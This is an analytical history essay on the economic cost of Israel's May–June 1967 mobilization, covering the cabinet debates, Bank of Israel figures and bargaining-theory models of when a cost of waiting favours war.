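Eshkol would not change his position. He didn't think the economy's difficulties in those weeks would be decisive, and he took responsibility for the losses and for the suffering in tens of thousands of workplaces. He cared most about winning and having some friends left afterwards, because Israel would need their help to rebuild its forces.

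Dayan's remark is the closest anyone in authority came to saying how long Israel could stay mobilized, but it is unclear when his two or three weeks began. If he was counting from the start of the call-up, they were nearly over, but if he was counting from 2 June, Israel could have waited until the middle or end of the month. He doesn't seem to have based his timetable on either date. He had already told colleagues that he wanted to attack on Monday 5 June, and he gave his three military reasons before mentioning the economy.

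According to the minutes, Yariv also mentioned in passing that Eugene Rostow, a senior State Department official, had spoken to Israel's ambassador on 29 May about the financial pressure on Israel. Washington had decided to draw up an emergency plan for extra economic aid. Aid that covered part of the cost of mobilization would have let Israel wait longer, but nobody at the meeting followed up. Ministers or generals who thought that money was about to run out would surely have asked how much the Americans were offering and when it would come.

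We shouldn't take Eshkol entirely at his word, because he was defending his own policy to angry subordinates and had reason not to concede their point. Within hours he had come much closer to their position. Salameh's introduction to the minutes describes a small meeting that afternoon at which Eshkol, Dayan, Rabin and the labor minister, Yigal Allon, supported an attack, to begin no earlier than 5 June, and Eban did not object. Oren writes that Eshkol held back until Meir Amit, the head of the Mossad intelligence service, returned from Washington that night. In both accounts, he was waiting for a better idea of how the Americans would react.

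### 3 June: what Washington expected

American officials were also trying to estimate how much waiting would hurt Israel. In *Memorandum From Robert N. Ginsburgh of the National Security Council Staff*, Ginsburgh (1967) told Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security adviser, how much his military experts thought each week of delay would hurt. They expected Israel to win whenever the war began.

| War begins | Time for Israel to reach the Suez Canal | Effect on Israeli casualties |
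|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 7–9 days | baseline |
| 4 June | 8–10 days | 5–10% more |
| 11 June | 9 days to two weeks | some further increase |

Ginsburgh expected Israel's position to get worse more slowly in the second week than in the first. After 11 June, he expected no change in the military balance until "the economic effects of mobilization began to affect military posture." He didn't say when that would be.

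By this estimate, the window had already narrowed considerably when Israel attacked. The estimate put numbers on a version of the question Shapira had asked the generals. It also placed the economic effects of the call-up at some point after the middle of June. But Ginsburgh was asking when the call-up would weaken the army, and factories could suffer badly for weeks before that happened.

Israel did far better in the war than he and his experts expected. The Israeli generals knew more about their own plans, and they thought delay was much more dangerous than he did. But he noticed that the alarm in Tel Aviv was out of proportion to the modest military harm he expected from waiting. He concluded that the Israelis were worried mainly about their political and diplomatic position, and did not suggest that they were worried about money.

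The CIA's *The Current Focus of the Near East Crisis* (1967), written the same day, describes "mounting pressure for a 'decision'" in Israel and a fast-growing belief that time was running out. Crowds had greeted Dayan's appointment with "go, go Moshe". The agency thought the Israeli military still expected to win but was increasingly nervous about the cost of the war and about an Egyptian first strike on cities or airfields. It did not list the cost of the call-up among the sources of pressure, even though it was looking for reasons Israel might not wait.

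### 4 June: the vote

Amit reported to Eshkol and a few colleagues in the early hours of 3 June. He thought that the United States would not open the straits by force but would not object if Israel attacked. He surprised everyone by advising Israel to wait another week and then send a ship through the straits. Avraham Harman, the ambassador to Washington, agreed. Allon replied that a ship would warn the Egyptians that an attack was coming. Dayan shouted that it was lunacy to wait and said that whoever let Egypt start the war would lose the land of Israel.

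Two men who knew Washington well asked for only seven more days. If Israel could not have sustained another week of mobilization, this was the time to tell them. In Oren's account, the objections were instead about surprise and the danger of letting Egypt move first.

The full cabinet met for about seven hours on Sunday 4 June. Yariv reported that Jordan's army was under Egyptian command, that Iraqi troops were entering Jordan and that the Egyptians in Sinai were moving into positions from which they could attack. Eban said American efforts against the blockade needed another week or more. Most ministers defended the wait, hoping it had earned Israel some credit abroad. Haim Gvati, the agriculture minister, teased those who imagined the great powers would ever tell Israel that the time had come.

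Yisrael Barzilai and Mordechai Bentov, ministers from the left-wing party Mapam, held out longest. They wanted to tell the great powers first that Israel's patience was at an end. Lozowick writes that they still held this view when the discussion closed, while Oren calls the vote unanimous, so they may have voted for a decision they disliked. The resolution authorized the army "to liberate Israel from the current siege" and to preempt an attack by the Arab forces. This wording proves little on its own, because a cabinet trying to justify a war would probably not have written that it could not keep waiting. But the recorded debate matches the wording fairly well.

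### How historians have weighed the cost

Oren takes the cost seriously, but he uses it to argue against the view that Israel wanted war. He thinks the government kept looking for a way out although it knew every day was costing it "dearly in resources, readiness and morale". The decision of 28 May and Eshkol's stubbornness on 2 June support him. He is less convincing when he writes that the blockade was already causing acute shortages of oil and essential food, since the straits had been closed for only about a week. Any shortage the blockade did cause would also have continued after the reservists went home.

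Popular accounts, by contrast, tend to treat the cost as one of the things that broke Eshkol's resistance. Sofer, in *Eshkol's steel nerves*, written for the war's fortieth anniversary, imagines the prime minister on an anvil with hammers coming down on him, among them an economy in which "factories and businesses were collapsing" and reservists who didn't know how much longer they could hold out. Sofer then quotes Eshkol's closing words to the generals on 2 June, that the most important thing was the military front. The minutes show that Eshkol said this in answer to Dayan, straight after denying that the economy would be decisive. Sofer leaves out this context, so a remark that counts against his list of pressures seems to fit it.

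Some social scientists have offered a different economic explanation. Israel had been in recession since 1966, and Yoav Peled and Yagil Levy argued that its escalation in the years before the war compensated for the state's retreat from its social principles. Oren objects that tens of thousands of declassified papers contain no reference to distracting the public from the economy, though politicians might not write such a thing down. Even if Peled and Levy are right, their argument concerns a slump that began months before the call-up, not the cost of waiting.

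Other historians put more weight on what Israel's leaders wanted or feared. Avi Shlaim, in a passage that Oren quotes, argues that Israel used military pressure in 1967 to try to bring down Nasser. This view has some support from Rabin, who said on 2 June that the main aim should be a crushing blow against Nasser, which would change the whole Middle East. Tom Segev's history *1967* emphasizes the gloom and panic in Israeli society. Roland Popp, in *Stumbling Decidedly into the Six-Day War* (2006), doubts that Egypt was about to attack and treats the war as a deliberate Israeli choice. If Popp is right about Egypt, something other than an imminent attack has to explain Israel's hurry. The cost of the call-up is one possible explanation. Two others, drawn from the generals' arguments, are that Israel was losing deterrence and that the Egyptian army was getting harder to beat.

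Gluska's emphasis on the clash between ministers and generals fits the minutes well and helps explain how the economy came up. Peled raised it as a complaint against a government he thought was dithering. Michael Barnett's *Confronting the Costs of War* (1992) compares how the Israeli and Egyptian states drew money and men from their societies over decades to prepare for war. That is relevant to why Israel had a reserve army, but much less to why it attacked when it did.

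### What changed in a week

Between 28 May and 4 June, the cabinet went from being ready to wait three weeks to being unwilling to wait one. A good explanation of the war's timing has to account for what happened in that week.

Jordan signed its pact with Egypt on 30 May, which gave Israel a third front to worry about. On 31 May Israelis concluded that the convoy plan had failed. Eshkol had thanked Johnson for promising to open the straits "by all and every means", and Johnson replied that he could not make that commitment. Amit came back believing that Washington would tolerate an Israeli attack. The Americans had also invited Egypt's vice president to Washington for 7 June, and Israelis feared that the visit would lead the United States to accept the blockade. Dayan and the opposition leader Menachem Begin had joined the government.

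The daily cost of the call-up had not changed much over the same week, and may even have fallen a little if the army had begun to release reservists. The total had gone up, but Israel could not recover that money by attacking or by waiting. So the daily cost is a poor explanation for the change of mind, unless the damage was speeding up and the economy was nearing a breaking point. Peled believed it was, but Eshkol, who had more information, disagreed.

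There is also little sign that the cost persuaded anyone. The ministers who mattered were those who had wanted to wait. Oren thinks Eban, the most stubborn of them, changed his mind because of messages from people close to Johnson, along with Amit's impressions and the loss of deterrence. Eshkol had been waiting to hear from Washington too. Shapira opposed an attack for almost two weeks before accepting on 4 June that time had run out. We don't know exactly what changed his mind, but his objections had been about allies, bombing and international opinion, and it would be odd if he had dropped them because of the factories. Harman came closest to arguing from exhaustion when he told Rostow on 31 May that the Israeli public "cannot stand it any longer", but he meant it as a warning to the Americans, right after learning that they would not guarantee the convoy.

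The cost could still explain why everyone talked in terms of days and weeks. No minister at these meetings appears to have proposed keeping the army in the Negev all summer, and a government with a cheaper army might have considered it. In that case, the cost would have limited how long Israel could wait, but other things settled the matter before Israel reached that limit. This is partly guesswork. On 26 May, when Eshkol rejected the advice to sit and do nothing, he said it was dangerous and didn't mention the expense.

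## What the call-up cost the economy, by the Bank of Israel's accounts

On 2 June the army's quartermaster general told ministers that the economy could no longer hold out, and the prime minister told him that it could. The Bank of Israel, the country's central bank, later published figures on output, jobs, investment and government borrowing in its report for 1967, and these largely settle which of them was right. Amounts are in Israeli pounds (IL), which traded at three to the dollar until November 1967.

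### A recession that left workers and plant idle

Israel's economy had grown by about 10 percent a year in the early 1960s, and by 1964 unemployment was only 3.3 percent. But wages were rising fast and imports far exceeded exports, so the government decided to slow the economy. Time reported on the policy, known in Hebrew as *mitun* (slowdown), in the months before the crisis. Finance Minister Pinhas Sapir described it as stepping back to leap forward. His planners had aimed for growth of 7.5 percent, but the economy grew by 1.2 percent. Seven thousand unemployed people marched through Tel Aviv demanding bread and work.

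The slowdown had other causes besides the policy. Tom Navon (2016), in a Hebrew-language history of the slowdown, points out that several huge projects ended at about the same time, among them the national water carrier, the Dimona reactor and the ports of Ashdod and Eilat. Fewer immigrants and less capital were arriving from abroad. The government reversed the policy in July 1966, too late to prevent a slump.

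According to *Population, Labor Force, and Employment*, a chapter of the Bank of Israel's 1967 report, the downturn began in construction and spread to the firms that supplied it. Workers who lost their jobs then bought less, and from the middle of 1966 nearly every industry was cutting back. Many employers at first kept people they didn't need because they expected a quick recovery, but began dismissing them around the end of 1966. In the first quarter of 1967 unemployment reached 12.4 percent, or about 115,000 people, not counting nearly 12,000 more on government relief work, whom the survey counted as employed.

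A call-up costs an economy less when there is slack, meaning idle workers and plant. Calling up a reservist who has no job doesn't reduce output. A firm with too little work can divide it among the people who stay, and one with idle machines can catch up later by running them longer. The Bank of Israel's *Resources, Uses, and Incomes* estimates that unused labor and capital could have added another 4 to 5 percent a year to gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produced.

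During the boom, most of the registered unemployed had been unskilled, but by early 1967 nearly half were skilled. A factory that lost a machinist to the army therefore had a better chance of finding another than it would have had in 1964, although many of the unemployed machinists must have been reservists themselves.

### What fell, and in which month

GNP reached its lowest point in the second quarter of 1967, below the second quarters of both 1965 and 1966. Investment hit bottom in the same quarter, which the Bank of Israel's *Main Economic Developments*, the report's opening chapter, attributes partly to the call-up and the war. These figures don't isolate the cost of waiting, because the quarter includes six ordinary weeks, the three weeks of waiting, six days of war and nearly three weeks afterwards when many reservists were still in uniform. Investment had also been falling since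 1965, and dropped by 18 percent in 1966, before the crisis with Egypt began.

The Bank of Israel's *Industry* gives monthly figures, which are more useful. Industrial output stopped falling around the start of 1967 and held steady through the spring. Production of durable consumer goods slipped in May, though the Bank could not tell whether the crisis was entirely to blame. In June total industrial output was more than 20 percent below its level in the previous months, and industrial employment fell sharply because of the call-up. By July employment had returned to its prewar level and output to its May level.

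So the big fall came in June, and only the first four days of June belong to the waiting period. May had nine to twelve days of full mobilization, depending on which date for the general call-up is right. The Bank's economists don't seem to have thought these days distorted the month badly. To estimate the normal level of industry in mid-1967, they averaged May and July and left out June.

A rough calculation gives the same impression. Industrial product (the value that industry adds to its materials) fell by 4.3 percent in 1967, and the Bank attributes about half of the fall directly to the war's disruption of production. That half equals almost eight days of normal output. June's loss of over 20 percent accounts for about six of those days, which leaves about two for May. If we add a proportionate share of June's loss for 1–4 June, a little under one day, industry lost somewhat less than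 three days of output during the waiting period. The Bank's "about half" and "over 20 percent" are round numbers, so the true figure might be two days or nearer four, but it is unlikely to be close to ten.

About 830,700 people had jobs in 1967, so 200,000 reservists would have been 24 percent of them. Industrial output fell by roughly the same proportion in June, a month that included a war. If missing toolmakers and drivers had stopped whole plants, output should have fallen by much more. Israeli industry still produced more than three-quarters of its usual output that month, the worst of 1967, although Avnery wrote that a call-up brings the economy to a halt.

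Some other sectors probably did worse. Nearly all construction work stopped during what the Bank calls the war period, though it doesn't say whether that includes late May. Road haulage shrank in the second quarter, presumably because the army had taken so many trucks. Exporters did better. They tried to fill foreign orders during the weeks of tension and generally completed any late ones after the war. The Bank thinks the war reduced industrial exports other than diamonds by about 5 percent over the year, but most of that came from lost trade with Eastern Europe rather than a shortage of factory workers.

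### An upper estimate and some lower ones

The Bank did not publish a separate cost for the waiting period, but its national accounts can be used to estimate the likely maximum. GNP in 1967 was IL 12,141 million, or about IL 40 a day for each of the country's 830,700 workers. If 200,000 reservists, all of them with jobs, were absent for all 21 days, and each absence cost the country the full IL 40 a day, the loss would be IL 8 million a day and IL 168 million in total, or 1.4 percent of the year's GNP.

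This is probably too high. The army called people up gradually, so by the dates and numbers given earlier the reservists lost between 2 million and 3.2 million days, not 4.2 million. Some also had no job to leave, about one in ten if reservists were unemployed at the same rate as everybody else.

The IL 40 also overstates the loss from one man's absence. Housing made up almost 12 percent of GNP, most of it an estimate of what homes were worth to the people who lived in them, and an apartment still provided shelter while its owner was in the Negev. GNP also includes the earnings of capital. If a weaver leaves and his loom stands idle, the country loses what both would have produced, but if a colleague takes over the loom, it loses only one person's work. Wages are a better guide to that smaller loss. Employees received 62 percent of national income, or about IL 26 per employee per day.

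The industrial figures provide a check that doesn't depend on counting reservists. Industry seems to have lost two or three days of output. If the whole economy lost the same number of days, the cost was between IL 67 million and IL 100 million.

| Assumption | Loss (IL million) | Share of 1967 GNP |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 workers absent for 21 days, at IL 40 a day | 168 | 1.4% |
| 2–3.2 million days lost, at IL 40 a day | 80–128 | 0.7–1.1% |
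| 2–3.2 million days lost, at IL 26 a day | 52–83 | 0.4–0.7% |
| Whole economy loses 2–3 days of output, like industry | 67–100 | 0.5–0.8% |

The lower figures may well be too low. A man's wage understates the loss if he is the only one who can repair the machines, or if the army has taken the truck that delivers the parts. The June figures suggest that such bottlenecks were not severe in industry as a whole, but they could have been severe in haulage or small workshops. About a quarter of working Israelis were not wage earners, and many of those worked for themselves. If a self-employed plumber was called up, his business might close until he came home.

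The estimates leave out fuel, ammunition, worn-out vehicles and food for the troops in the desert. They also leave out losses from fear. Civilian demand shrank in the second quarter, and some people who put off buying a refrigerator in May would have done so even if Israel had manned its army differently.

Even the upper estimate is small compared with the uncertainty in the national accounts. The Bank warns that its figure for GNP growth in 1967 could be off by as much as two percentage points. The cost of the waiting period therefore can't be identified in the annual totals, and any apparent sign of it there is probably an effect of the recession.

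### The army's $20 million a day

The $20 million a day that Oren attributes to the army is IL 60 million at the official exchange rate. That is nearly twice Israel's entire GNP, which was about IL 33 million a day, so the figure can't be lost output.

The resulting total of $420 million for three weeks doesn't fit the budget either, even if the army was including its own spending. According to the Bank of Israel's chapter on the public sector, spending on defense and special budgets rose from IL 1,132 million in 1966 to IL 1,908 million in 1967. That increase of about $260 million had to cover the war and the rearmament that followed as well as the waiting period. If we charge all of it to those three weeks and add the upper estimate of lost output, about $56 million, the sum is still more than $100 million short.

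The army may have been counting something else, such as the future cost of fighting a better-prepared enemy, or the number may be wrong. Either way, a minister who believed it would have thought the wait was costing several times more than it was, since even the upper estimate of lost output is only $2.7 million a day.

Sapir later gave a much larger total. JTA's *Six Day War Cost Israel 1 Billion 120 Million* reports that he told 400 leaders of British Jewry at a fundraising convention that the war had cost $1.12 billion, which is more than a quarter of Israel's GNP for the year. He was trying to show how heavy Israel's burdens were and did not separate the cost of the fighting from the cost of the wait, so the total can't be used to work out a daily cost.

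### How the government paid

The government had to supply a mobilized army while its income was falling. It collected IL 637 million in taxes in the second quarter of 1967, 8 percent less than a year earlier. In April and May it covered the gap by borrowing heavily from the central bank, which in effect created money. Only some of this borrowing was for the army, because the budget year had begun in April with a deficit planned to put the unemployed back to work, and the first reservists did not leave home until the middle of May.

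Creating money on that scale usually pushes up prices and draws in imports that must be paid for in foreign currency. But in 1967 there were enough idle workers and machines to meet extra demand, and prices stayed almost flat until the end of the year. People were also holding on to their money. The Bank of Israel's *Money Supply, Credit, and the Banking Institutions* records that cash held by the public rose by IL 115.5 million in May, more than five times the April increase, and that people kept it at home. The central bank's lending to the government more than replaced the money withdrawn from the banks.

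From June, much of the money came from Jewish communities abroad. Appeals raised $226 million more in 1967 than in 1966, and net sales of Israeli development bonds rose from $11 million to $175 million. Between May and August the central bank lent the government IL 546 million, but the government and the Jewish national institutions deposited IL 653 million with it, mostly from the emergency campaigns. Israel's foreign currency reserves rose by $217 million over the year.

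Eshkol could not have spent that money in May. Foreign-currency reserves fell slightly over the first five months of the year, and the Bank did not publish monthly figures for May to July because of wartime emergency regulations. We also don't know whether donors would have given as much to a country that was only waiting. The threat was obvious by late May, which suggests that many would have given something, but a fourth month of mobilization may have been a weaker reason to give than a quick victory.

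The government still had ways to raise money at home. The Knesset approved two supplementary budgets only after the war had begun. The government introduced a defense levy on income tax in June and sold a special defense loan to the public, mostly in the third quarter. If the treasury had been close to exhausting its resources, the government would probably have tried some of these measures earlier.

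### Whether anyone could have known this in May

The Bank concluded that Israel had met the demands of the war, and of the period of tension before it, "without shaking the economy". It credited "the margin for expansion which the recession created". In a boom like that of 1964, there would have been few spare workers, and borrowing from the central bank would have raised prices and imports more quickly.

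The Bank had reason to find a benefit in the recession. The remark comes in a passage listing what the slowdown had achieved, and Navon notes that the Bank's governor, David Horowitz, said he had coined the word *mitun* to stress that the slowdown was temporary and had a purpose. But the claim that the economy was not shaken doesn't depend on his view of the policy, because industrial employment and output had recovered by July, and by December output was 20 percent higher than at the start of the year. Military orders after the war account for much of that growth, so the recovery doesn't show that the call-up did no harm. The Bank thinks the tension and the war probably delayed the recovery by some months.

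A more serious objection is that the Bank was writing in 1968. Ministers in May 1967 had no June production figures and did not know the war would last six days. If they believed the economy was close to collapse, that could have pushed them toward war even if they were wrong.

They did know about the slack, however. Unemployment had been Israel's main economic issue for a year, and the government had just started a budget designed to reduce it. So Eshkol had grounds at the time for telling the generals that the economy's difficulties would not be decisive. But most people don't see 12 percent unemployment as a strength. A minister could easily have seen a weak economy taking another blow, and the Bank's argument that the weakness had made the blow easier to absorb is not obvious in the middle of a crisis.

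The daily cost may also have been about to rise. A factory can get through two weeks by using up its stocks, putting off maintenance and asking its remaining staff to work late, but after two months the stocks are gone, the machines are breaking down and foreign customers have found other suppliers. A self-employed reservist may have enough savings for one missed month but not for three, and a recession is a bad time to borrow. If losses grow like this, the average for the first three weeks is a poor guide to the sixth or the tenth, and Peled could have been right that the economy was heading for serious trouble even though he was wrong about its condition at the time.

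The Bank's figures are some evidence that the call-up would not have broken the economy quickly. Many reservists stayed in uniform for much of June, so industry went without a large part of its workforce for about five weeks, including the war, and then recovered within a month. But that recovery followed a victory, with consumers spending again and the army placing large orders. Workers returning in July from an unresolved standoff would have found fewer customers.

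The government could also have limited the cost. According to the Israel Ministry of Defense, the army had already released some reservists to relieve the economy. With more time, it could have rotated units or sent home the workers industry needed most, while employers trained some of the unemployed to replace the rest. These measures would each have slowed the rise in losses, but rotation and release would also have left fewer soldiers facing the Egyptians.

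On 28 May the cabinet accepted a delay that would have lasted until about 18 June, two weeks longer than it actually waited. At the upper estimate of IL 8 million a day, those two weeks would have cost IL 112 million, or 0.9 percent of annual GNP. If the daily loss had doubled, they would have cost 1.8 percent. That would have hurt a country in recession, especially the families of the self-employed, but the economy would not have collapsed. A wait lasting into the autumn would have been more serious. Citrus, one of Israel's main exports, contributed most to output in the first months of the year, so the May call-up came at a convenient time. If the army had still been in the Negev that winter, the economy would have been short of citrus pickers as well as machinists.

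## When a daily cost of waiting favors attack and when it favors standing down

Two more weeks of waiting in June 1967 would have cost Israel about 1 percent of a year's output. Whether waiting was worth that cost depends on how likely it was to bring a settlement, an Egyptian attack or nothing at all. Political scientists have since explained why states fight even though fighting is expensive, and in their explanations a daily cost plays a smaller and less intuitive role than it does in popular accounts of 1967.

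### Why an expensive standoff should end in a deal

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why wars happen at all. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some way to divide what they are fighting over that both would prefer to war. He imagines two players who have to split $100. If they fight, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum, so fighting is worth $30 to each of them. Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting.

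The argument assumes that there is a true chance of victory, even if the two sides disagree about it; that leaders don't enjoy gambling; and that they can divide what is at stake, with side payments if necessary. These assumptions seem modest. Lake (2025), in *When Everyone Loses*, still treats war as a failure that leaves everyone worse off than a compromise would have.

The cost of keeping armies mobilized doesn't by itself explain why two sides fight. A war may end the expense, but so would an agreement that sends both armies home. The cost gives both sides a reason to agree sooner, so something else has to explain why they can't agree. Fearon gives two main explanations. The first is that each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other doesn't, and has an incentive to exaggerate them. The second is that one side can't trust the other to keep a bargain once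 breaking it becomes advantageous.

### When keeping the peace costs more than war

Powell points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that most models of this kind include the cost of fighting but not the cost of maintaining an army. In his alternative, two states divide their income between arms and consumption. Each can pay to deter the other forever, or it can attack and, if it wins, stop paying. If both are very patient, at least one prefers war when war would destroy a smaller share of income than the share they spend on arms plus the disadvantage of being attacked instead of attacking.

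Suppose that war would permanently destroy 20 percent of the two sides' joint income. If arms take 25 percent, peace costs more than war. If arms take 15 percent, neither side attacks unless the advantage of being on the offensive is worth more than the 5 percent difference.

In 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He apparently thought deterrence would work but wondered whether the country could bear the expense. The United States kept paying until the Cold War ended, so even a cost that alarms a president need not lead to an attack.

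Coe (2012), in the doctoral dissertation *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, argues that the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 because containing Saddam Hussein had come to look more expensive than fighting. Containment required sanctions, inspections and forces based near Iraq. But Coe adds that an expensive peace isn't enough by itself to cause a war, because two governments that trusted each other and had nothing to hide would drop the expensive measures and keep the savings. A war also has to remove the expense, because any part that continues after victory counts as a cost of fighting too.

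Staying at peace may be most expensive when attackers have a moderate advantage. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, argue that states do worst in that case because they have to arm heavily to deter each other. Deterrence is cheap when defense is much easier than attack, and if attack is much easier, war is likely but tends to be short.

These arguments apply better to an open-ended cost than to one that lasts a few weeks. By the upper estimate, full mobilization took nearly a quarter of Israel's daily output. A government that expected to lose that share of its output every year would have had a strong economic case for a war that removed the threat, but three weeks at that rate came to only 1.4 percent of one year's output. So a government has to ask how long the wait is likely to last and how it might end.

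### Whether to wait one more day

Suppose a mobilized state can attack now, which is worth W after allowing for the chance of losing, the dead and the diplomatic damage. If it waits a day, a settlement worth S arrives with probability p, and the rival strikes first with probability h, leaving the state with an outcome worth only L. Otherwise the state faces the same choice the next day. Each day of waiting costs c.

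Waiting one day and then attacking is worth pS + hL + (1 − p − h)W − c. Attacking now is better if W is larger than that, which simplifies to:

p(S − W) < h(W − L) + c

The left side is the expected gain from waiting another day for a settlement, and the right side is the expected loss from a first strike by the rival, plus the holding cost. If none of the values change from day to day, a state that should wait today should keep waiting until there is a settlement or the rival strikes.

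An example with invented values can show how much the holding cost affects the decision. Suppose a settlement is worth 100, an attack 60 and being struck first 10, with a 2 percent daily chance of a first strike and a holding cost of 0.5 a day.

| Daily chance of a settlement | Expected gain from waiting a day | Expected loss, without holding cost | Expected loss, with holding cost | Better choice |
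|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Wait |
| 3% | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Attack, but only because of the holding cost |
| 2% | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Attack, even if waiting were free |

The holding cost changes the decision only if the daily chance of a settlement is between 2.5 and 3.75 percent. If nothing else intervened, the average wait would be 40 days at the lower chance and 27 days at the higher one. A state that expects a settlement in less than 27 days should pay for the mobilization and wait. If it expects a settlement to take more than 40 days, it should attack even if somebody else pays.

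The width of this band is c divided by (S − W), so the cost matters more to a state that expects an easy victory. If an attack were worth 80 instead of 60, the band would be twice as wide, running from 7 to 9.5 percent. It would also start at a much higher chance of settlement, because a confident state has less to gain from a deal and would lose more if it were struck first.

The gap between W and L is the advantage of striking first, and Fearon shows that it can rule out peace even when waiting has no daily cost. In his $100 example, if whoever attacks first wins 70 percent of the time, attacking is worth $50 to each player after the $20 cost of fighting, and only an exactly even split would stop them both. At 75 percent, no split would stop them both. He thinks such cases are rare, and that even in July 1914 leaders didn't reason this way. More often, the advantage of striking first leaves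 fewer workable bargains, which makes every other obstacle to agreement more dangerous.

### The third option

So far the state can only attack or wait. It could also send its reservists home without a settlement, as Israel began to do in 1960 with the Egyptian army still in Sinai. Q is the value of standing down, taking into account everything that might follow, including an attack on a weakened border or the expense of calling the reservists up again.

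With a 3 percent daily chance of a settlement, waiting until something happens is worth 54, from (pS + hL − c)/(p + h). Attacking is worth more, at 60. The state should therefore attack if standing down is worth 40, but stand down if that is worth 70.

The holding cost can even produce peace. Suppose that standing down is worth 62. Without the cost, waiting would be worth 64, so the state would stay mobilized and accept a 2 percent chance every day of being attacked. The same half point a day that made war the better choice in the table lowers the value of waiting to 54, so the state stands down. A holding cost pushes a state to stop waiting, but whether that leads to war depends on how bad standing down looks.

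Leaders affect that themselves. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways for a government to show that it is serious. It can sink costs by spending money up front, for example on mobilizing troops, or it can tie its hands by making a commitment that its public would punish it for abandoning. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. In terms of the rule, a leader who ties his hands lowers Q.

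Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* (2018) estimates that raising the domestic penalty for backing down makes a country stand firm more often in 78 percent of the pairings it covers, counting each pair of countries once in each direction. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, is skeptical because a leader is locked in only if backing down would be worse than war, and he finds it hard to believe that injured national honor often outweighs the destruction of lives and property. But the commitment can matter even if the leader isn't locked in, because a modest penalty for backing down is enough when attacking and standing down are nearly equal in value.

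A government can also reduce the cost of waiting, without giving up its position, by releasing some of its reservists. With a 3 percent chance of a settlement, cutting the holding cost from 0.5 to 0.1 this way once again makes waiting better than attacking. But if the smaller army tempts the rival and the daily chance of a first strike rises from 2 to 2.5 percent, the benefit disappears. Partial release is therefore a good option only for a state that doesn't think its rival is about to attack.

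### When the window is closing

The rule assumes that an attack will be worth as much tomorrow as today. Israel's generals thought it would be worth less, because the Egyptians were laying mines and bringing up divisions. If W falls by some amount each day, that amount, multiplied by the probability that nothing else happens first, is added to the holding cost on the right side of the rule. A daily loss of half a point in military prospects affects the decision about as much as half a point in lost output.

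When the window for attack is closing, however, comparing today with tomorrow no longer gives an exact answer. If the chance of a settlement is 4 percent a day and the value of attacking falls by 0.2 a day, waiting one day and then attacking is slightly worse than attacking now, so the rule favors attack. But if the state never attacks and waits as long as it takes to get a settlement, it can expect about 62, compared with 60 for attacking now. The rule misses this because it looks only one day ahead, while the advantage of a settlement over an attack grows as the attack loses value.

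It can also err in the other direction, because a rival that is growing stronger may offer worse terms later. If the settlement on offer fell from 100 to 95, waiting would be worth only 58 and attacking would be better again. This is close to Fearon's explanation of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it doesn't expect the stronger rival to attack. The rival would like to promise now that it will still offer good terms when it is stronger, but nobody can enforce that promise. Powell finds the same problem behind several kinds of war, and stresses that the shift in power has to be large and fast to cause one.

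The opportunity to attack can also improve with time. In the first days of a call-up, units are still assembling, and each day of training makes an attack more valuable. A state at that stage has a reason to pay for a few more days of mobilization even if it has already decided on war.

### Money already spent

After 20 days, the state in the example has lost 10 points by waiting. It can't recover them whatever it does next, so they lower the value of every option equally and shouldn't affect the choice. Counting only what happens from that day on, an attack is still worth 60. Slantchev writes that sunk costs "cannot affect the decision to attack".

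Slantchev's main point is that mobilization costs money but also improves the chance of winning. In his model, a state holding some territory decides how heavily to mobilize without knowing how much its challenger wants the territory. The challenger sees how heavily the state has mobilized and either leaves the territory alone or mobilizes in turn. Either side can then back down before war begins.

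In one of his examples, war would be very costly for the challenger. The defender mobilizes lightly and accepts a 67 percent chance of having to give up the territory, and there is no war. In another, war would cost the challenger almost nothing. The defender mobilizes more than three times as heavily, and the chance of war is 19 percent. So a large call-up can deter a challenger, but it can also end in war if the defender has misjudged how much the challenger wants the territory.

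In a further example, mobilizing gives the defender a reason to fight. Before he mobilizes, giving up the territory is worth 0 to him and even the best available war is worth −0.02, so he would rather give it up. Once he has spent 0.37 on his army, giving up would leave him with −0.37 and fighting with at least −0.05, so he would fight. Both figures include the 0.37 already spent, so that sunk cost doesn't affect his choice. Without it, giving up is worth 0 and fighting is worth at least 0.32, because he now has an army ready to use. He would have the same reason to fight if an ally had paid for the army.

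In Slantchev's model, though, the defender pays for mobilization only once, with no further cost while he waits. He also knows less than the challenger, and the results quoted here assume that defending is slightly easier than attacking. The model therefore shows how mobilizing changes the value of war, but not how long a mobilized state should hold out.

Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, comes closer to describing a holding cost. He separates sunk costs from "installment costs", which a state has committed to but not yet paid. If the United States builds a nuclear base abroad to reassure an ally, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. He puts the upkeep of one such base in Europe at roughly $260 million a year. He focuses on what other governments infer from such payments, and notes that they may doubt whether the payments will continue. That doubt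 is greater for a call-up, which a government can end at any time.

Leaders may still treat money they have spent as a reason to fight, and after three weeks in the desert it is natural to feel that the sacrifice has to produce something. Sometimes this is a mistake. But a prime minister who says that the country can't have gone through all this for nothing may be worried about how voters or enemies will react if the army comes home without having gained anything. That reaction would be a future consequence of standing down, so it is a valid reason against doing so. Outside observers will find it hard to tell whether a leader is making the mistake or worrying about the reaction.

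### A rival that can wait more cheaply

The rival's choices partly determine the chances of a settlement or a first strike, and a rival that loses little by waiting may choose to do nothing.

With a 5 percent daily chance of a settlement, waiting is worth about 74 points to the state in the example if it loses nothing by waiting, and about 67 if it loses half a point a day. The state would turn down an immediate offer of 70 in the first case but should accept it in the second. A rival that loses less by waiting can therefore gain several points without fighting. If the state's best alternative to a settlement is to stand down, the rival may gain still more by offering nothing and waiting for the reservists to go home.

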